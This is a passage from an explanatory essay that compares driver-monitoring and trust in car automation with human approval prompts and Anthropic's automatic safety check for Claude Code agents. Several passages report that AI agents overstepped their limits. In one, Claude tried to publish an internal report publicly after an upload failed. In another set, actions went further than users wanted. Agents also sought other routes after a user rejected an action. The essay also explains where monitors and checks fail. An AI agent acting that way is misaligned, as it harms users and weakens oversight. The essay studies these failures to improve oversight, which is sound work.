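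Other training has had a similar effect on trust. Safe-D, an American research programme on transport safety, reports that any training before driving raised trust compared with none. In a 2026 trial in Japan, 55 people new to Level 2 systems heard one of three five-minute briefings before a simulated drive. One gave only basic instructions, another explained how the system senses the road, and the third stressed its limits. Average trust in the three groups rose from 51–59 out of 100 to 64–72, and the size of the rise did not differ significantly between groups. Even the briefing on limits was followed by a small, immediate rise in trust.

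The briefings did make some difference to behaviour. When the car ahead braked hard at the end of the drive, people who had learned how the system senses the road typically took over in 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those who had heard about its limits. The group with basic instructions typically took 2.7 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. The briefing on limits may have seemed irrelevant because it warned about rain and fog, and the simulated drive had neither.

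### Explaining a takeover request

Drivers might learn more from an explanation of something they have just experienced. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. The car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. All the drivers first read a manual that listed these and other limits.

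They then drove through 13 scenes, many of which combined fog with a bend, so the reason for a takeover request was often unclear. A third of the drivers heard only "Take over!" Another third also heard the cause, such as "Sharp curve". The rest heard the request and the cause, and after switching the automation back on, they heard a ten-second explanation of why it could not handle the situation.

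In a final scene, the car approached a sharp bend without issuing a request and then switched itself off. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about a second and a half later. Afterwards, the drivers judged whether the car could handle each of the 13 earlier scenes.

| What drivers heard | Median score out of 13 | Took over before the car switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
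| Request and cause | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request, cause and explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The explanations clearly helped drivers learn which scenes the car could handle as well as which it could not. It could handle five of the 13, so a driver who distrusted it everywhere would have scored 8. Drivers who heard only the request did little better than that, even though they had read the manual. At least half of those who heard the explanations got every scene right.

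The results for behaviour are less certain. Naming the cause raised scores but hardly reduced crashes. Adding the explanation cut crashes from six to one, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the explanation had no effect. The drivers had also met the same clear, sharp bend four scenes earlier, and they had no phone or other task to distract them. Someone who is reading when no request comes may not see the bend, even if she understands the car's limits well.

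Matsuo and colleagues did not report trust ratings, but they cite an earlier study by Körber, Prasch and Bengler in which explanations after takeover requests made drivers feel they understood the car better but did not affect their trust. Unchanged trust may be acceptable if drivers know when to take over, since a driver can trust the car on an open road and still take control before a sharp bend.

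### Preconceptions that outlast a warning

The clearer display in Gothenburg hardly reduced wrong actions, so drivers' earlier beliefs may be too strong for any display to correct. The simulator results show that people can learn a new system's limits, but they don't rule this out, because the drivers were 22 to 28 years old and had never used an automated driving system. Someone who has used cruise control for ten years might be harder to teach.

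People also forget what they have learned about a system when nothing reinforces it. Singer and Jenness describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people learned about adaptive cruise control and then drove with it ten times over two months. They tended to forget the limits they never encountered. Drivers may therefore forget a warning about a rare failure long before the failure occurs, so they may need reminders or occasional practice in a simulator.

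Leaving out the limits does not protect trust in the long run either. In another experiment that Singer and Jenness describe, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of cruise control: an accurate one, one that omitted its problems, or one that added problems it didn't have. The group whose description omitted the problems lost trust over three simulated drives and ended with the least trust of the three. A carmaker that wants customers to keep using a feature therefore has a reason to be frank about its limits.

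Some carry-over is better handled by changing the system to fit people's habits. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (*Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, 2024) compared the manuals of nine car brands and found that the brake pedal, the steering wheel and the accelerator switch off different functions in different cars. They also asked 838 drivers who would be in control after the driver of a Level 2 car pressed the brake. Eighty-seven percent said the driver would control the speed, but only 77 percent said the driver would also steer. In a car whose brake pedal turns off both automated speed control and automated steering, most of the remaining 23 percent could leave nobody steering.

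Kim and colleagues recommend consistent controls across brands. If braking always had the same effect, what a driver learned in one car would apply in the next, and no warning would be necessary. But standard controls can't remove the difference in the driver's duties between Level 2 and Level 3, and could make it harder to notice.

### What this means for coding agents

Software companies could use any of these methods when programmers move from code completion to an agent. The driving studies suggest that a general warning, such as "the agent can make mistakes", will do little. It doesn't specify which work to check, and programmers who take it seriously may waste time checking changes that are fine.

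A more specific warning is harder to write for an agent than for a car. A driver can see fog or a sharp bend coming, but tasks that are hard for an agent may not look hard. A new model can also make a lesson about typical errors out of date within months. It is easier to describe what the agent can do. A notice at first use could warn the programmer that, unlike his completion tool, the agent can change files he has not opened and run commands he cannot undo. The notice would stay accurate even if the next model made fewer errors.

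Explanations after an error could also help. If the programmer in the online-shop example were told that the report on cancelled orders now shares a function with the order page, he would learn to check shared code more closely without coming to distrust simple wording changes. But in the simulated car, the correct reason for each takeover request was always available. An agent that has misunderstood a task may not detect the error or may explain it wrongly, so the explanation might have to come from a colleague or a separate check.

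To apply this section's test, researchers could give regular users of code completion the same new agent, show half of them a notice about what it can do, and plant errors in some of the agent's changes to shared code. The notice would pass the test if the users who saw it found more of the planted errors without spending longer on the correct changes.

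## Attention monitoring, approval prompts and automatic checks

Names and training are meant to correct what people believe about a system. Other designs act while the system is running and don't depend on the user's beliefs. A car can sound an alarm when its driver looks away, whether she is bored or years of cruise control have made her too trusting. A coding agent can wait for approval before it deletes a file, however much the programmer trusts it.

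### What happens when a driver looks away

A Level 2 car first has to detect that the driver has stopped paying attention. Some cars use a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head, and others use sensors in the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't respond to a first alert, the car takes a series of further steps. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the test manual for the institute's ratings, sets deadlines for these steps, counted from when the driver's attention lapses.

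| Step | What the car does | Deadline for a top score |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | Gives two kinds of signal, such as a sound and a message | 10 seconds |
| Escalation | Adds a third kind, such as a pulse of the brakes, or starts to slow down | 20 seconds |
| Slowing | Begins slowing to 10 mph or less | 35 seconds |
| Call for help | Contacts emergency services or a help centre | Any time during the emergency procedure |
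| Lockout | Keeps the automation off until the driver restarts the car | Once she has taken back control |

At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 1,100 metres in 35, so it can reach a hazard before its driver looks up even if it issues every alert on time. On Volvo's test track, drivers had only about three seconds to avoid an obstacle. Alerts can shorten lapses in attention and perhaps discourage them, but they may come too late for a driver who looks away just before a hazard.

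IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems. Ten missed at least one of the first two deadlines, and seven gave no two-signal alert within 15 seconds. A Lexus system gave one after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements.

Overall, one system was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, though software updates may have improved some of them since. Both Ford systems met the alert deadlines but were still rated poor, because cars also lose points for faults unrelated to attention, such as letting the automation run while the driver's seat belt is unfastened.

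### Satisfying the monitor

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars and killed three people. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs where the drivers were looking.

In the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, the driver looked at the car's central screen for four seconds and at the road for one. No glance at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. BlueCruise alerts a driver who looks away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road usually restarts the count. A driver who repeatedly looked at the screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 could spend 96 percent of a trip looking away without an alert.

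The IIHS deadlines apply only when a driver looks away continuously, so they don't address this problem. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, also requires cars to detect repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard should have detected the pattern. However, he had already received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and had gone back to the screen, so another alert might not have saved anyone.

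In the Philadelphia crash, the car recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver in the crash was also impaired by alcohol and going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better monitoring might not have prevented it.

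Monitoring through the steering wheel is even easier to satisfy. In the month-long Tesla study, Autopilot measured attention mainly by the force on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the first-stage alerts, but apparently hadn't moved it enough for the sensor to detect. In about 3 percent of all alerts, they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

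The silent alerts also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time before the alerts, 56 percent during them and 74 percent afterwards. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns against training drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

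The stronger measures seemed to change behaviour. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one person accounted for most of them. But drivers can avoid a lockout by responding to alerts faster, without paying more attention the rest of the time. These drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked away more as the month went on.

The inequality *pL* > *c* can be extended to show when an alert should lead to real checking. Write *t* for the effort of the easiest response that silences the alert. If ignoring the alert costs more than that, the driver can either respond without checking, at an expected cost of *pL* + *t*, or check properly at a cost of *c*, which also silences the alert. She will check if

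$$pL > c - t.$$

A nudge of the wheel takes almost no effort, so *t* is close to zero and the alert hardly affects whether she checks. If the car accepts only a two-second look at the road, *t* is closer to *c*, because looking is much of the work of checking. But the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle while looking at it showed that checking involves more than looking.

### Letting the driver steer too

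Carmakers can also design the automation to keep the driver physically involved. Some Level 2 systems keep working when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while others stop steering.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of four makes of car. Ford and Nissan systems allowed shared steering, while General Motors and Tesla systems did not. Participants watched videos from the driver's point of view, including one of passing a pickup and trailer whose tyres touched the lane line. Users of the shared-steering systems were 40 percent less likely than the others to say they would pass it hands-free, and 48 percent less likely if the trailer had been weaving. The two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free on an empty road.

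Most participants thought their own system would keep helping if they steered, even when it wouldn't, so their beliefs about the design probably don't explain the difference. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become less willing to steer when they keep having to reactivate the system. Shared steering may also preserve a useful habit from cruise control, which leaves all the steering to the driver.

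The survey can't establish that shared steering caused the difference, because people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from those who buy Teslas and General Motors cars. It also recorded what people said they would do, not how they drove. Rules about hands-free driving probably don't explain the difference, since each group included one make that allowed it and one that did not.

### Approving actions and approving plans

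A permission prompt has the same weakness as an alert that the driver can silence with a nudge. The programmer can press "approve" with almost no effort and without reading the command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic sees the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but careful review could also produce a high rate, because most individual actions are harmless, such as running a test or listing the files in a folder. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9 percent of actions.

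A plan also gives the programmer more to object to. If he had a 3 percent chance of rejecting each step, independently of the others, his chance of objecting to at least one step in a 16-step plan would be

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39.$$

People could therefore reject 39 percent of plans without reading them more carefully than they read prompts. Some users may also have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, not because they found a mistake.

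Plans are probably still easier to judge than raw commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and diffs give users the most information, while most prompts show only a one-line raw command. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompts had told them too little.

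In the online-shop example, a plan listing all three places where the agent would change the query might have reminded the programmer about the report on cancelled orders. But a plan rarely covers what the agent will do when something goes wrong. Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site because an upload had failed, and only a check on the action itself could stop that.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way after a user rejects an action. It recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single command. It also suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than from growing trust.

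### People and an automatic check compared

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, in which an AI model reviews potentially harmful actions before they take effect. To compare this check with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

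The testers rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little to the automatic check in this experiment. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

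The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands in longer sessions, about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like complacency, since they had just approved dozens of harmless commands. But testers who clicked through without reading would have reached 50 prompts sooner than careful ones, so those who got that far may have been less careful from the start. The check's success rate did not change with session length.

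Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work longer, so an outside group should repeat the experiment. The testers were also working in a test environment instead of on their own code, so *L*, the loss if an error got through, was close to zero and they had little reason to read carefully. Programmers would probably catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands aimed at their own live database, though the experiment can't show how many more.

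The automatic check may also do worse on real mistakes, which are often less obvious. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Some of these actions were in the test because an Anthropic employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in their own work.

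Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval using its grading of flagged sessions, described earlier. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent involved serious harm (graded 7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check.

This comparison would be more informative if it included sessions that the safety system did not flag. If the system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones, there would be 0.63 cases of serious harm per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 automatic ones. The automatic check would look worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if people used auto mode for longer or riskier tasks. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates.

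All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users also chose between manual approval and the automatic check, which was not yet the default, so the two groups may have differed in skill or caution. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result, but the experiment is better evidence that the check catches more dangerous commands than people do.

### Asking only about actions that matter

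People might review approval prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of which can't be undone, and one of those 50 is dangerous. If the agent asks for approval only for those 50 instead of all 1,000, the programmer has more time to read each prompt, and one prompt in 50 is for the dangerous action rather than one in 1,000.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that sets permissions in roughly this way. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or changing files elsewhere in the user's home folder, partly because editing some of those files could alter the agents' own permissions.

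Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions before checking them. Anthropic exempts reading files and editing code inside the project from review, because reading changes nothing and programmers can inspect and reverse edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the automatic check. A fast filter that errs towards blocking runs first, and a second stage then examines whatever the filter blocked more closely. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4 percent. However, the two stages together also let through more dangerous actions than the filter alone.

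The type of action is only a rough guide to its risk, since deleting a temporary file is harmless but deleting the only copy of a customer database is not. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. A programmer could then quickly approve deleting the temporary file and stop to think before deleting the database.

Standing permissions, like the Python rule in the earlier example, can also outlast the situation they were meant for. Auto mode partly avoids this by ignoring very broad permissions like that one, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

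Some cars require similar approval from the driver. To do well in the IIHS ratings, a Level 2 car must have the driver start or confirm every automated lane change. In the 2024 tests, only Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving changed lanes without any input from the driver. This approach suits lane changes, which a driver can often postpone for a few seconds, but a car can't wait for approval before it brakes for a pedestrian.

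### Trusting the check instead

With an automatic check, a programmer has to trust the check to stop dangerous actions instead of trusting the agent never to attempt them. That could be an improvement even if he trusts the check too much. In the experiment, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If the same held in real work, auto mode would allow more harm only if the agent attempted almost eight times as many dangerous actions, for instance because its user gave it longer and riskier tasks. If the check missed 17 percent of dangerous actions, as in the earlier test, the threshold would be about five times as many.

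Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more proposed code changes. Those users may already have been more productive, and the figure doesn't measure how risky their tasks were. But it gives no sign that people assign the agent so much extra work that the benefit disappears.

A greater danger is that programmers will rely on the check for things it doesn't cover. It is designed to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, not to verify that the code is correct. In the online-shop example, the agent broke the report on cancelled orders through ordinary edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. A programmer whose trust has low functional specificity might assume that the code needs less reading when auto mode is on.

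Users can't easily learn how often the check fails, because they see each action it blocks but may not notice a dangerous action it allows until someone finds the damage. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include a blocked action. Each block may make a programmer more confident in the check, even though the programmer can't tell from a block what the check has missed.

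The agent and the check can also fail for the same reason. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If someone asks Claude to "clean up" some work, both the agent and the check may treat this as permission to delete more than the user meant. To make this less likely, the check reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations can't influence it, but both can still misinterpret a vague request.

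Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer who follows this advice still has to recognize which changes are high-stakes, perhaps after weeks of leaving all other changes to the automatic check.

None of Anthropic's tests measured whether people trust the check too much. Researchers could test this by giving programmers the same agent and planting errors in code that the check does not review. A randomly chosen half would have the automatic check, and the rest would have permission prompts. If the group with the check found fewer of the planted errors, they might have transferred their trust in the check to the agent's code. A third group with neither the check nor prompts would help rule out another explanation, that prompts keep people more alert.
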